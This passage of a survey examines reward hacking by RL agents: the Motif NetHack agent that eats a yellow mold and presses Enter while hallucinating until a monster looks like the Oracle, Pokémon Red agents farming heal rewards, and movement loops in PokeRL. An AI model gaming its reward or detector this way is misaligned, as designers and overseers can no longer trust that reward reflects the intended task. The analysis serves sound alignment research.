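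The conditions still follow the story closely. For *9:05*, both the story and the score include a Pop-Tart and a shower. Both omit changing clothes, which Peng and colleagues list among the sensible things a player could do before work. An agent that showered, ate and went to work without changing clothes would therefore get full marks for common sense. The score is good evidence that the story changed what the agent did, but much weaker evidence that the agent became more sensible in general.

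### What the human readers add

The readers' preference for the agent with the story in *9:05* is useful because they did not use triples or a list of conditions and could object to things that both had left out.

The samples are small, however. The percentages for *9:05* are consistent with 11 readers, of whom seven preferred the agent with the story, one preferred the other agent and three saw no difference. Peng and colleagues report this result as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided sign test on seven against one gives a p-value of about 0.07. The *See Doctor* result was not significant, and its percentages are consistent with 13 readers, of whom seven preferred the agent with the story and three preferred the other. Only two more readers preferred the other agent in *See Doctor* than in *9:05*, which is too small a difference to conclude that the method worked in one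 game and failed in the other.

Readers may also have been unable to tell when a command had failed. Peng and colleagues say the transcripts included the game's observations, but the *See Doctor* example in their appendix lists only locations and commands. Someone who reads "drink hot water" there will assume the agent drank it.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether readers could recognise a character. They trained agents on stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum in LIGHT, a platform for fantasy text games. Between 58% and 73% of readers picked the agent trained on the right story over one trained on another character's, and 12% to 24% picked the wrong one, so the stories did produce recognisable differences. But the thug's story ends with a watchmaker dead on the floor, while the hand-written condition for that character requires only that the agent hit him.

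### Stories and triples from ChatGPT

Peng and colleagues also had ChatGPT write some of the stories. ChatGPT had limited information about the games, and one of its stories for *9:05* includes a cup of coffee, which the game does not contain. A triple for drinking the coffee would never match, so it would not change the agent's reward. In *9:05*, 71.43% of readers preferred an agent trained with ChatGPT's stories and 14.29% preferred the agent without a story.

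A mistake in the triples can do more damage than a missing object. In a separate demonstration, Peng and colleagues gave ChatGPT a story in which an adventurer gets a sword from the armory, and asked which triples the story would add to the game's knowledge graph. ChatGPT answered with (sword, in, Armory), which is true only until the adventurer takes the sword.

An agent trained on that triple would earn the reward by walking into the armory and seeing the sword, if it recorded objects in the same form. The detector would be wrong from the start, whatever the agent learned. Peng and colleagues do not report training an agent on these triples.

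### Later versions of the method

In *Dialogue Shaping*, Zhou, Peng and Riedl (2023) had one copy of ChatGPT question another about how to win a game and then write the target graph from the answers. They kept only triples with "you" as the subject, a filter that would have removed (sword, in, Armory).

They also judged the agents by the game's own reward of 15 points for winning. This reward did not depend on the graph, so an agent could not raise it by collecting false matches, although such matches could have slowed its learning. In one game, the agent with the graph learned the best policy in about 10,000 steps, compared with about 90,000 for the agent without it.

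In *Thespian*, Cui, Peng and Riedl (2023) went back to writing the rewards by hand to control their experiments more closely. They trained one agent to play both a thief and an adventurer, and measured how many of each character's rewarded actions it took. The 2024 study of adventurers and hunters also scored its agents by the rewards they collected. Neither study reports gaming, but an agent that had learned to trigger the rewards falsely would have scored well in both.

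## NetHack: meeting the Oracle by hallucinating

An agent trained by Story Shaping could in principle have earned reward for a breakfast it never ate, but Peng and colleagues report no agent that did. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learned to set off its detector without the event. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. It ate a hallucinogenic monster and waited until the hallucination made another monster look like the Oracle, instead of making the long trip to her.

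This agent had two rewards. A hand-written rule gave one when the agent appeared to have met the Oracle. The other came from a language model's preferences among the short messages NetHack displays to describe the game, such as "You kill the newt!" Neither reward came from a human-written story, but both depend on a program that registers events. As in the pharmacy, what the program registers can differ from what happened.

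### The Oracle and her symbol

A NetHack player explores a dungeon one level at a time, fighting monsters and collecting equipment on the way down. The game generates new levels for every playthrough, and a character who dies stays dead. The screen is a grid of text symbols. The player appears as an @, and a yellow mold, a kind of monster, appears as an F.

The Oracle sells hints about the game. She is always on a level from the fifth to the ninth, according to the NetHack Wiki's *Oracle (level)*. There is only one Oracle, and the NetHack Wiki's *Oracle (monster)* lists her speed as zero, so she never moves.

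Finding the Oracle is one of the tasks in the NetHack Learning Environment, software that lets learning programs play the game and rewards them for particular goals. In Klissarov and colleagues' experiments, the agent earned 50 points for finding her and nothing for getting closer. An agent that begins by pressing keys at random will almost never get five levels down, so it has almost no successes to learn from.

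In the forum post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, Pierluca D'Oro, one of the paper's two lead authors, says the detector fires if the Oracle's symbol is in a square near the agent's. In ordinary play, an agent beside that symbol has almost certainly reached the Oracle, since she is unique and stays put.

Hallucination breaks that connection because the character sees monsters as randomly chosen other creatures, and the detector relies on the same altered view. If a rat next to the agent happens to look like the Oracle, the detector fires falsely. The detector can also miss the real Oracle, because a hallucinating agent would probably see her as something else.

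The fault was therefore in the detector before anyone trained an agent on it. It did little harm as long as no agent hallucinated next to a monster for long. Meta AI's *NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* describes the environment's goals as "only proxy tasks" for measuring what current models can do. A rule that is good enough for that purpose can still be a poor training reward.

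### Turning messages into a reward

The second reward came from Motif. In this method, a language model compares pairs of game messages, a smaller model learns to predict its choices, and the smaller model's output becomes an intrinsic reward.

Klissarov and colleagues first collected about 10 million observations from games played by an existing NetHack agent at many stages of its training, so the games ranged from poor to fairly good. They drew 500,000 pairs from these and asked the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 which message in each pair was better, allowing it to answer that neither was. In the prompt, they told it to prefer agents that raise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs, and did not mention the Oracle.

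In one example, Llama 2 chose a message that mentioned a helmet and "a staircase up here" over one that reported only solid stone. Its explanation was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, but in NetHack this wording refers to stairs that go up. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages. The second reward therefore contained errors of its own, though they are not known to have affected what followed.

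The smaller model gives each message $m$ a score $r(m)$. The probability that it assigns to message $a$ being preferred to message $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

For example, if $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 0.5, the probability is about 82%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit Llama 2's choices as well as possible. An answer of "neither" moves the two scores closer together.

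Before giving the scores to an agent, Klissarov and colleagues set everything below the median to zero, to remove some of the noise. They also reduced the reward for repeated messages:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. If the first appearance gives 1 point, the second gives 1/8 and the third 1/27. The total stays below about 1.21 points however often the agent brings the message back. Quixote's tree and Story Shaping's rule about new triples prevent reward loops in a similar way. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the count, agents got stuck pursuing armour and weapons that they could not use with their available actions.

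Agents trained only on Motif's reward lived longer, killed more monsters and even scored higher than agents trained on the game score. Every player starts with a pet, and killing it raises the score. The agents trained on the score killed their pet in 99.4% of games, and those trained only on Motif's reward did so in 33.4%, although the second figure varied widely between training runs.

### Adding the two rewards

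For the Oracle task, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = 0.1\, r_{\text{int}} + 10\, r_{\text{task}}$$

The task reward is 50 points when the detector fires, or 500 after weighting. A message that scores 1 contributes 0.1 the first time it appears, so one firing of the Oracle detector adds as much reward as 5,000 such messages. The intrinsic reward can guide an agent that has no other signal, but once the agent finds any way to make the detector fire, the task reward dominates.

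According to D'Oro's post, an agent trained only on the task reward never found the Oracle and learned nothing. An agent trained only on Motif's reward played sensibly but never found her either. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues knew of no earlier method that had made real progress on the task without copying human players.

The 30% is an average over ten training runs, so it doesn't show whether every run succeeded in about three games out of ten, or a few runs succeeded nearly always and the rest hardly ever.

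### What the agent did

Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never went past the first level. Instead, it had learned the following routine.

1. The agent stays alive for thousands of turns, moving in circles, until it comes across a yellow mold.
2. It kills the yellow mold.
3. It immediately eats the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen.
4. It begins to hallucinate. The effect of a yellow mold lasts 200 turns, according to the NetHack Wiki.
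5. It looks for another monster and stays beside it without attacking, even though the monster may attack.
6. The monster's appearance keeps changing. When it looks like the Oracle, the detector fires and the agent collects the reward.

The Oracle is never above the fifth level, so any success detected on the first level is false. The agent almost never left the first level, so nearly all of its successes must have been false firings. In the notation used for the pharmacy, $P(E \mid D)$ was close to 1 for a player who walks down to the Oracle and close to 0 for this agent, even though the detector used the same rule for both.

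There is also good evidence that the agent learned to exploit the fault rather than running into it by chance. It normally attacks monsters, but step 5 requires it to stop. Holding back is dangerous and earns no reward for a kill, so the routine makes little sense except as a way to set off the detector. However, this evidence comes from watching the trained agent play, and Klissarov and colleagues illustrate one episode in detail but don't count in how many successes the agent followed every step.

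One commenter on D'Oro's post asked whether the language model had suggested the trick. Another, who had talked with the author, answered that reinforcement learning had found it. Motif's design supports this answer. Llama 2 only compared messages from games that another agent had already played, and Klissarov and colleagues did not update the reward model while the new agent learned. Llama 2 therefore received no information about the new agent's situation and could not have suggested the trick.

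Its preferences may still have helped with some of the steps. The highest-scoring messages include several about killing monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat, one of a sewer rat and one of a rothe. Rewarding such messages would make an agent more likely to kill a yellow mold and try eating its corpse. The reward for hallucinating itself is less clear. The game displays "Everything looks SO boring now" when a hallucination wears off. This message is among the lowest-scoring, but the cut at the median sets its score to zero, so the agent was not penalized when the hallucination ended.

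### The odds of seeing the Oracle

A reader with the username quiet_NaN, who evidently knew the game well, doubted that the routine could succeed so often. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucinated monster should rarely look like the Oracle. If each look is an independent draw in which every type is equally likely, the chance of seeing her at least once in $n$ looks is

$$1 - \left(\frac{384}{385}\right)^n$$

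With one look per turn, a character would need to spend about 137 turns next to a monster to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle. The reader argued that a beginning character would be unlikely to survive that long unless the monster was its pet, and that a pet keeps moving away.

The problem is worse than this calculation suggests, because the 30% success rate is for the whole routine, including the wait for a yellow mold. If the agent started hallucinating in only half of its games, the last step would have to work in 60% of those games. That would take about 353 looks, but the hallucination lasts only 200 turns.

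One of the two lead authors looked at the agent's behaviour again and replied with a detail that isn't in the paper. Pressing Enter changes the hallucinated appearances without using up a turn, so the monster can't attack and the hallucination doesn't wear off. The agent can therefore stand next to a monster and press Enter until the monster looks like the Oracle.

This answers the objection about the odds. On average, the agent would need 385 presses, and 886 presses would give it a 90% chance. As first released, the environment deducted 0.001 points for an action that did not advance the game's clock. At that rate, the agent would lose less than 0.4 points over 385 presses and gain 50 for the Oracle. The hard part is then reaching a monster while hallucinating, which is probably why the routine failed in most games. The reply doesn't give figures for how often the agent used the Enter key,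 so this explanation of the 30% is an inference.

The reader also pointed out that corpses from the first level don't provide enough food for an agent to stay there indefinitely. The reply doesn't deal with this directly. Klissarov and colleagues had changed the environment so that an agent could eat any food it carried, which the original version mostly prevented. This change may have helped the agent last thousands of turns.

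### Which symbol counts

The same reader asked whether the detector might respond to any @. The Oracle shares that character with about 80 other types of monster, including shopkeepers. If any @ counted, an agent could trigger the detector by walking up to a shopkeeper on the second or third level. Hallucinating would also work much faster, since roughly one look in five would produce an @.

The author replied that the condition is specific to the Oracle's symbol. This is possible because NetHack gives each type of monster its own number, called a *glyph*, before choosing a character to draw. A shopkeeper and the Oracle both appear as @ on the screen, but their glyphs differ, and programs can read the glyphs from the environment. The author doesn't mention glyphs, but only a glyph test fits the reply, because the @ character doesn't distinguish the Oracle from other humans.

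Testing the glyph is more precise than testing for an @, but it doesn't remove the fault. During a hallucination, the game displays a random glyph for each monster, so a rat can have the Oracle's exact glyph number. The detector would need the monster's true identity, which the displayed glyph no longer contains.

### Altering what the detector sees

D'Oro calls the behaviour *wireheading*, in which an agent gets reward by acting on its own senses or reward signal instead of on the world. Here the agent made an ordinary move in the game that changed the input to the detector. Krakovna and colleagues' term *reward tampering* fits less well, because the agent did not change the program that calculates its reward or the number that the program outputs.

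The closest parallel among the earlier examples is the pharmacy robot that keys a false sale into the till. The NetHack agent instead altered its own perception, which affected the detector because both used the same view of the dungeon. Researchers had deliberately built this possibility into a small test with simulated tomato plants, but in the Oracle task it was unintended.

The shared view included the information needed to reject the false firing. While the agent hallucinates, the game displays "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen, but the detector did not use this.

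### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call the general phenomenon *misalignment by composition*. Two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour when an agent trains on them separately, but training on their sum leads to behaviour the designers did not want. The researchers suspect this could also happen in chat assistants, which developers often train on several rewards at once.

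Motif's reward trained the agent to survive and fight, and the task reward was given when the Oracle appeared. An invented example shows why the agent needed both. Suppose an untrained agent has a 1 in 50 chance of living long enough to meet a yellow mold, a 1 in 100 chance of then killing and eating it, and a 1 in 200 chance of afterwards staying beside a monster until the Oracle appears. It would complete the routine once in a million games. If Motif's reward raises the first two chances to 1 in 2 and 1 in 5, the agent completes it once in 2,000 games. Over 100,000 games of practice, it would have about 50 successes to learn from, whereas without Motif's reward it would most likely have none.

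The task reward already gave credit for hallucinated Oracles before it was added to the other reward, although the name can suggest that two sound rewards became unsound when combined. The agent trained on the task reward alone behaved acceptably only because it was too weak to exploit this flaw, which D'Oro acknowledges when he counts an incompetent agent among the aligned ones. A more capable agent might have found the same trick with the task reward alone. The experiment shows that testing rewards separately can miss a faulty detector, but it doesn't show that adding them causes the fault.

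A comparison of language models points the same way. Klissarov and colleagues repeated the Oracle task with rewards from smaller versions of Llama 2, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters. Agents trained with the 70-billion-parameter model found the Oracle much more consistently, and the paper presents this as good performance. But with the default prompt, the largest model's agents were the ones that hallucinated. If the others had the same two routes to success, the better language model mainly produced more false firings. (How capability affects exploitation in general is a question for the later discussion of training.)

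### A reworded prompt

Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt for Llama 2. They asked for much the same judgement, but called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked which was more likely to show improvement, and told the model to comment on its uncertainty. They used the same 500,000 pairs and replaced only Llama 2's answers.

The agent trained with the new answers learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the Oracle instead of learning to hallucinate. In a separate test where agents had to maximise the game score, the choice between the two prompts made no significant difference, so the new wording had not simply produced a much better reward.

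Neither prompt mentions the Oracle or hallucination, and a person comparing them would have little reason to expect such different agents. A plausible explanation is that small changes in the intrinsic reward affect which route to the 50 points an agent finds first. Once the agent has been rewarded for one route, training makes it more likely to take that route again and gives it less reason to explore the other. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's sensitivity to wording and the training that followed, but don't test this more specific explanation.

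The result also offers little reassurance about the detector, which had not changed. An agent trained with the second prompt would still have received 50 points for finding a hallucinated Oracle. Someone who had tried only that prompt would have seen the agent solve the task as intended, with no sign of the fault.

### Success only when sober

For the other check, Klissarov and colleagues did change the detector. In their *oracle-sober* version of the task, the agent succeeds only if it is next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. The table below compares this version with the earlier experiments.

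| Reward | Prompt for Llama 2 | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | Oracle's symbol nearby | No success |
| Motif only | Default | Oracle's symbol nearby | No success, sensible play |
| Sum of both | Default | Oracle's symbol nearby | About 30%, almost always on the first level |
| Sum of both | Reworded | Oracle's symbol nearby | Agent goes down to look for the Oracle |
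| Sum of both | Default | Symbol nearby and no hallucination | Some success, at a lower rate |

Klissarov and colleagues plot the lower rate but give no number for it in the text. They describe the performance as satisfying. Their claim to have made the first progress on the task without human demonstrations depends largely on the lower rate and the reworded prompt, because the 30% rate mostly measured something other than finding the Oracle.

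Agents trained only on Motif's reward also did slightly better than the baselines on oracle-sober. A few of them may have reached the real Oracle, although D'Oro's post says such agents never found her. Motif's reward encourages going down the stairs, so an occasional meeting would not be surprising.

The sober version also strengthens the case that the original agent was exploiting the detector. When hallucinating no longer worked, an agent trained with the same kind of combined reward could learn to reach the real Oracle. Reaching the Oracle was therefore hard but possible, and the agent in the original task had instead learned to hallucinate, which succeeded more often.

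Klissarov and colleagues call the new version "un-hackable". It blocks the routine they had found, but they added the condition only after seeing it, and the condition excludes only false firings that involve hallucination. They suggest a better prompt could help agents actually reach the Oracle more often. She lives in only one of the two branches that lead down through the dungeon, so a prompt that favoured that branch would make an agent more likely to meet her.

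## Pokémon Red: rewards from the game's own story flags

The NetHack agent could fool the Oracle detector because the detector relied on what the character saw. A training program for the Game Boy game Pokémon Red can instead use the game's record of its story. The player travels from town to town, training creatures called Pokémon and using them in fights to defeat eight gym leaders and then the Champion. When the player completes a step in the story, such as delivering a parcel, the game's script sets an *event flag* by changing a bit in memory from 0 to 1. A program that rewards the agent when these bits change is using an event detector that the game's developers wrote for their own purposes.

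Agents trained with such a reward learned to exploit the part that rewarded healing, which was separate from the story flags. The researchers reported no case of a story flag firing without its event.

### How the game records an event

pret's *enumerate events*, a set of edits to a volunteer reconstruction of the game's code, gives each event a number. Eight flags fit in one byte, so event $i$ is in byte $\lfloor i/8 \rfloor$ of the flag memory, at bit $i \bmod 8$. The flag for beating Misty, the gym leader in Cerulean City, is number 191. Since $191 = 23 \times 8 + 7$, it is bit 7 of byte 23, counting both from zero.

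After the player beats Misty, a script displays her message, sets flag 191 and tries to put an item in the player's bag. The script sets flag 190 only if the item fits. Otherwise, flag 190 stays at 0 and the player can come back for the item later. A detector that looked for Misty's offer on the screen would fire in both cases, so it wouldn't show whether the player had received the item.

The game also uses the flags to decide what happens next. Flag 37 records that the player has received the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopedia, and setting it increases the start menu from six entries to seven. A wrong flag would therefore disrupt the game for ordinary players, so the developers had a reason to get it right long before anyone trained an agent on it.

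### From flags to reward

The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy and lets other software read its memory. *The Pokémon Environment*, the documentation for a project to train an agent to finish the game, describes the basic loop. The training program sends a button press to the emulator, lets the game run for a few frames, and returns a new observation and a reward.

To pay for story events, the program can compare the flags before and after each step. If $b_i(t)$ is the value of flag $i$ at step $t$, and each new event is worth $w$ points, a simple version of the reward is

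$$r_t = w \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; b_i(t) - b_i(t-1)\bigr)$$

If one button press leads the script to set two flags, the agent earns $2w$. Flags that were already set earn nothing.

This detector reads the game's own story flags, so it does not have to interpret a sentence, as Quixote did, or recognise anything in an image. The difference matters even for simple rewards, such as those for exploring. *PokemonRedExperiments*, by PWhiddy, first rewarded an agent for reaching screens that looked new, and in a second version rewarded new map coordinates instead. Coordinates change only when the character moves, whereas an animation or an open menu can make the screen look new while the character stands still.

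### Flags that can mislead

The game can clear some flags after setting them. In the Vermilion City gym, the player searches rubbish bins for two hidden switches. Finding the first switch sets a flag, but a wrong guess at the second clears it, and the player must start again. Under the formula above, an agent could repeatedly find the first switch and then guess wrong, earning $w$ each time it finds the switch.

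The program can prevent this by remembering which flags it has already rewarded. A cruder fix is to reward the agent only when the total number of set flags exceeds its previous maximum, but this can miss events. Suppose 20 flags are set. Finding the first switch raises the total to 21 and earns a reward, and a wrong guess lowers it to 20. If the agent then beats a trainer, the total returns to 21 and the agent gets no reward for the win.

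Other flags can be set even if the event they are named after hasn't happened. When the player beats Misty, the script also sets the "beat trainer" flags for the two other trainers in her gym, whether or not the player has fought them. According to a comment in the code, this deactivates the trainers, so they no longer challenge the player. In Celadon City's gym, the script does the same for seven trainers.

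In the game, such a flag means that the trainer will not start a fight, but a training program that rewards every flag would count it as a victory. An agent that went straight to Misty and won would earn $4w$ if it had room for her item: $w$ for beating Misty, $w$ for the item and $2w$ for two trainers it had never fought. It would earn the same total if it fought both trainers first. The rewards for the unfought trainers would be false firings by construction, and the agent would need no trick to cause them.

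*The Pokémon Environment* doesn't name any flags that its developers had to exclude or correct. The game's code shows only that a reward counting every flag would have these faults.

### An agent with four kinds of reward

Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, credit Marco Pleines and colleagues with the first comprehensive reinforcement-learning agent for Pokémon Red, published in 2025. Pleines's team combined four rewards:

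$$R = R_{\text{event}} + R_{\text{nav}} + R_{\text{heal}} + R_{\text{lvl}}$$

The agent earned $R_{\text{event}}$ for completing story events, $R_{\text{nav}}$ for exploring, $R_{\text{heal}}$ for restoring its Pokémon's health, and $R_{\text{lvl}}$ for raising their levels. The team intended the event rewards to guide the agent through the story. Some were for optional steps, such as accepting a potion from another character, and others were for required ones, such as winning a gym badge.

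The standard agent started with Squirtle, one of the three starter Pokémon, after the parcel delivery. It beat Brock, the first gym leader, in 99% of games and reached Cerulean City in 85%. It beat Misty in only 27% and never finished all the tasks in Cerulean City, which human players finished every time. The agent took about 25,300 steps to reach the city, compared with about 11,200 for human players.

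None of the agents got past the tree that blocks the way to the third gym. To remove the tree, a player must obtain an item, use it to teach a Pokémon the move Cut, and use Cut in front of the tree. The flags give no reward for most of the menu choices in between, so an agent would have to find the whole sequence largely by accident.

### Healing for its own sake

A Pokémon faints when it loses all its health. If all the player's Pokémon faint, the player blacks out and wakes up at an earlier point on the route. Visiting a Poké Center, where Pokémon recover, moves that point forward. A reward for healing encourages these visits, but the agent also receives it for healing that doesn't get it any further.

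Agents that started with Bulbasaur found a way to heal almost indefinitely by fighting wild Zubats, Pokémon that live in the Mt. Moon cave. Zubat's Leech Life drains Bulbasaur's health and Bulbasaur's Leech Seed takes it back, so the fight could go on for a very long time. The agent earned a reward whenever Bulbasaur recovered health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent went to a Poké Center and collected another reward for healing.

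Some agents with Charmander, the third choice, stayed near their home town instead. They fought wild Pokémon and went back to the player's mother, who heals the team for free. The table compares agents trained with and without the heal reward.

| Starting Pokémon | Heal reward | Heals per game | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Beat Misty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | Yes | 12.8 | 99% | 85% | 27% |
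| Squirtle | No | 1.5 | 99% | 91% | 7% |
| Charmander | Yes | 25.9 | 69% | 53% | 2% |
| Charmander | No | 2.7 | 94% | 88% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | Yes | 399.3 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | No | 8.7 | 97% | 26% | 0% |
| Agent chooses | Yes | 33.8 | 79% | 75% | 29% |
| Agent chooses | No | 5.8 | 97% | 45% | 1% |

With Bulbasaur, the heal reward raised heals from about 9 to about 399 per game, and the agents stopped reaching Cerulean City. The two versions differed only in the reward, so this is strong evidence that training moved the policy towards the exploit.

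The other agents' results varied widely between training runs. When the agent chose its own Pokémon, it beat Brock in 79% of games on average, with a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. Four runs at 99% and one at zero would produce almost exactly these figures. The team did find that at least one of the five runs in this experiment had settled into healing at home.

Removing the heal reward also caused problems. Without it, agents almost never visited Poké Centers, so they had to walk further after each blackout. The Squirtle agent's success rate against Misty fell from 27% to 7%.

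The healing detector was accurate throughout, firing only when Bulbasaur recovered health. The flaw was that the agent could reverse the event and be rewarded for it again. An unrestricted reward for entering the bank in Robbery World has the same flaw, but in Pokémon Red agents learned to exploit it.

### Other side effects of the reward

The story events also influenced the agents in an unintended way, though none fired falsely. When agents chose their own Pokémon, they consistently took Charmander, even though Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Reaching Squirtle takes one more action than reaching Charmander, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more. Choosing any of the three immediately earns an event reward and a level reward, so agents get these rewards soonest by choosing Charmander.

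A single action seems too small to matter, but the team used a discount factor of 0.997, and beating Brock takes more than 3,000 steps. One point at that distance is worth

$$0.997^{3000} \approx 0.00012$$

at the time of the choice. Delaying an immediate reward of one point by one step costs 0.003, about 25 times as much. The agent also learned from stretches of 2,048 steps at a time, too short to include both the choice and the fight. The flag for receiving a Pokémon was correct, but its reward favoured the nearest one.

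The agents also often skipped Misty and went on towards the next town. The team suggested that essential events might need larger rewards. This is a problem with how much weight the event was given, since the agents received Misty's flag only if they beat her.

Agents without the level reward reached the most milestones on average, 4.60 of the seven tracked, compared with 4.19 for the standard agent. The difference is not large given the small number of runs, especially since results varied more without the level reward. These agents ran away from many wild Pokémon and carried an average of 1.6 Pokémon instead of 3.5. Their strongest Pokémon reached about the same level as the standard agent's because battles with trainers provided enough experience early on. The team expected the small party to become a handicap later in the game.

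Agents needed a reward for exploring, but making it too large hurt their performance. Without it, they visited about 35 positions and completed no milestones. When the team multiplied it by ten, agents beat Brock in only 4% of games. They also visited fewer positions than the standard agent, presumably because progress in the story opens up new areas.

### Why the story flags were harder to fool

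An agent can set a flag only by pressing buttons that get the game to run the right part of its script. The script usually has its own checks, such as the check for room in the player's bag. Changing what appears on the screen does not set a flag, whereas a hallucination was enough to trigger the Oracle detector.

Most of the important flags also stay set. An agent can lose and recover health hundreds of times, but it can receive the Pokédex only once. In *The Pokémon Environment*, the training program periodically erases its record of where the agent has been during a long game, so that the agent can earn exploration rewards in the same places again. The emulator keeps running, and the game's flags don't change.

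A correct flag still does not show how the agent completed the event. An early version of that project put drinks in the player's bag when the player entered a department store. Later in the game, a guard lets the player into a city in return for a drink, so an agent could set the flag for this exchange without having learned to buy anything. The developers had added the drinks to make their work easier, and they later removed them.

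The results also don't rule out training an agent to set these flags falsely. Pleines's agents rarely got beyond the second gym, so they never had the chance to exploit many of the later flags. A more capable agent might find a bug in the game that changes its memory directly.

### PokeRL's events

Mudireddy and Patibandla's detector reads six values from memory: the character's two coordinates, the current map's number, the number of Pokémon in the party, whether a battle is happening, and a Pokémon's health. It infers events such as "entered tall grass" or "battle started" from these values rather than from the script's flags.

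The values are accurate, but the program still has to interpret them. None of the six values shows whether the character is standing in grass, so the program has to infer this, for example from the coordinates. A larger party could mean that the player has caught a Pokémon or been given one. If the party is already full, the game sends a new catch to storage and the party size does not change. A catch detector that used only party size would therefore fire on gifts and miss catches made with a full party. Mudireddy and Patibandla report neither error, and their short tasks gave the agent little opportunity for either.

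The agents trained on three tasks: leaving the player's house, reaching tall grass, and winning the first battle against a rival. The main rewards were as follows.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving to a new tile | 1 |
| Distance moved | 0.2 per unit |
| Visiting a position for the first time | 0.5 |
| Changing to a new map | 10 |
| Entering a map for the first time in an episode | 5 |
| Reaching a large unexplored area | 2 |
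| Starting a battle | 10 |
| Entering tall grass | 20 |
| Catching a Pokémon or winning the rival battle | 50 |

In early experiments, agents walked back and forth between two tiles to collect small movement rewards. They also pressed the A button over and over or did nothing. One learned to save the game after going downstairs. Mudireddy and Patibandla removed the Start and Select buttons, which the agent had used to open menus, and added penalties for repetition.

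The penalties apply when an agent visits the same tile more than three times, repeats a short pattern of buttons, or keeps returning to the same small area. An agent loses 0.1 points for pressing the same button more than three times in a row, and another 0.2 after five. Mudireddy and Patibandla kept the penalties small because larger ones had made training collapse.

Small penalties may not stop every loop. The table lists the reward for changing maps separately from the reward for a first visit, which suggests that an agent might earn the 10 points more than once on the same map. If so, it could keep earning them by going up and down the stairs in the player's house. Even with ten steps per trip and a penalty of 0.2 points per step, the agent would gain 8 points per trip. Two trips would earn more than going outside, which gives 15 points and ends the episode. Mudireddy and Patibandla do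 not report this loop, and their agent usually left the house, so the loop may not have been possible or the agent may not have found it.

### Fewer loops, by the same measure

Mudireddy and Patibandla counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one position more than ten times or triggered the detector for repeated button patterns more than 20 times. With the new penalties, the share of such episodes fell from 41.2% to 4.7%, in samples of 1,000 episodes each.

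This shows that the agents responded to the penalties, but the test uses the same signals as the penalties. Quixote's consistency test has the same limitation. An agent walking in a large circle could repeat itself for a long time without visiting any tile more than ten times.

The results for button presses are also mixed. Before the changes, 32.1% of actions were presses of A, 28.4% were no action, and 27.2% were movements. Afterwards, movements rose to 68.2%. Mudireddy and Patibandla also report that the entropy of the actions, a measure of how evenly the agent uses them, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. But 1.21 bits is too low to fit the earlier percentages, which would give about 1.9 bits even if the agent had moved in only one direction and used only one of the remaining buttons. By that calculation, the agent used its actions less evenly after the changes, although it moved much more.

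They also gave the agent a map of the places it had already visited as part of its observation. In a separate comparison over 300,000 steps, this raised the average number of different positions visited per episode from 34.2 to 48.1. The number of positions is better evidence of exploration than the count of loops because it measures where the agent went.

After training, the agent left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in about 60%, and won about half of its battles against the rival. When the researchers tested the agent, a person sometimes had to step in during dialogue. Mudireddy and Patibandla did not compare these success rates with and without the penalties, so it is unclear how much reducing loops helped the agent complete its tasks.

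## Story generators rewarded for reaching a chosen verb

The Pokémon Red agents could set a story flag only by getting the game's script to set it. A program that writes stories can trigger an event more easily, because it writes the text that the event detector reads. In *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*, Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018) trained such a program to end its plots on a chosen kind of verb, such as "marry".

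Training raised the share of plots that reached the chosen verb from 38% to about 94%. But in a published example where the goal verb stood for falling in love, the plot ends with some people adoring a party.

### Plots made of events

The program writes events instead of sentences. Each event has four slots, for a subject, a verb, an object and one further noun:

$$e = \langle s, v, o, m \rangle$$

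WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from specific to general, provides broader terms for the nouns. VerbNet, a catalogue of verbs grouped by meaning and grammar, provides a class for the verb. The sentence "Alexander met her" becomes four parts: a person, the verb class meet-36.3-1, a female and an empty slot.

Tambwekar and colleagues took their plots from film summaries. The full collection was too varied, so they sorted it into 100 groups and kept one that resembled soap operas. They chose two VerbNet classes as goals, admire-31.2 for falling in love and marry-36.2 for getting married.

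The program stops writing when it produces an event with the goal class or an end-of-story marker, or when the plot is 15 lines long. A plot succeeds if its final event has the goal class. The event detector therefore compares only one slot of that event with the goal class. It does not check who marries whom or anything that happened beforehand.

### Rewards for getting closer

The generator began as a language model that predicted each event from the one before it. Tambwekar and colleagues trained it further with REINFORCE, a method that makes an output more probable in proportion to the reward it earned. When the model follows an event $e$ with a new event $e'$, whose verb is $v'$, training changes the model's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, by

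$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R(v')\, \nabla_\theta \log P(e' \mid e; \theta)$$

where $R(v')$ is the reward for the new verb and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

A reward only for reaching the goal would come too rarely to teach the model much. Tambwekar and colleagues therefore used *reward shaping*, which adds rewards for steps along the way. They reasoned that "meet" tends to come shortly before people fall in love in a story, while "leave" tends to be further away, and they calculated such distances from the film plots. For a verb $v$ and a goal verb $g$, the distance part is

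$$r_1(v) = \log \sum_{s \in S_{v,g}} \bigl(l_s - d_s(v,g)\bigr)$$

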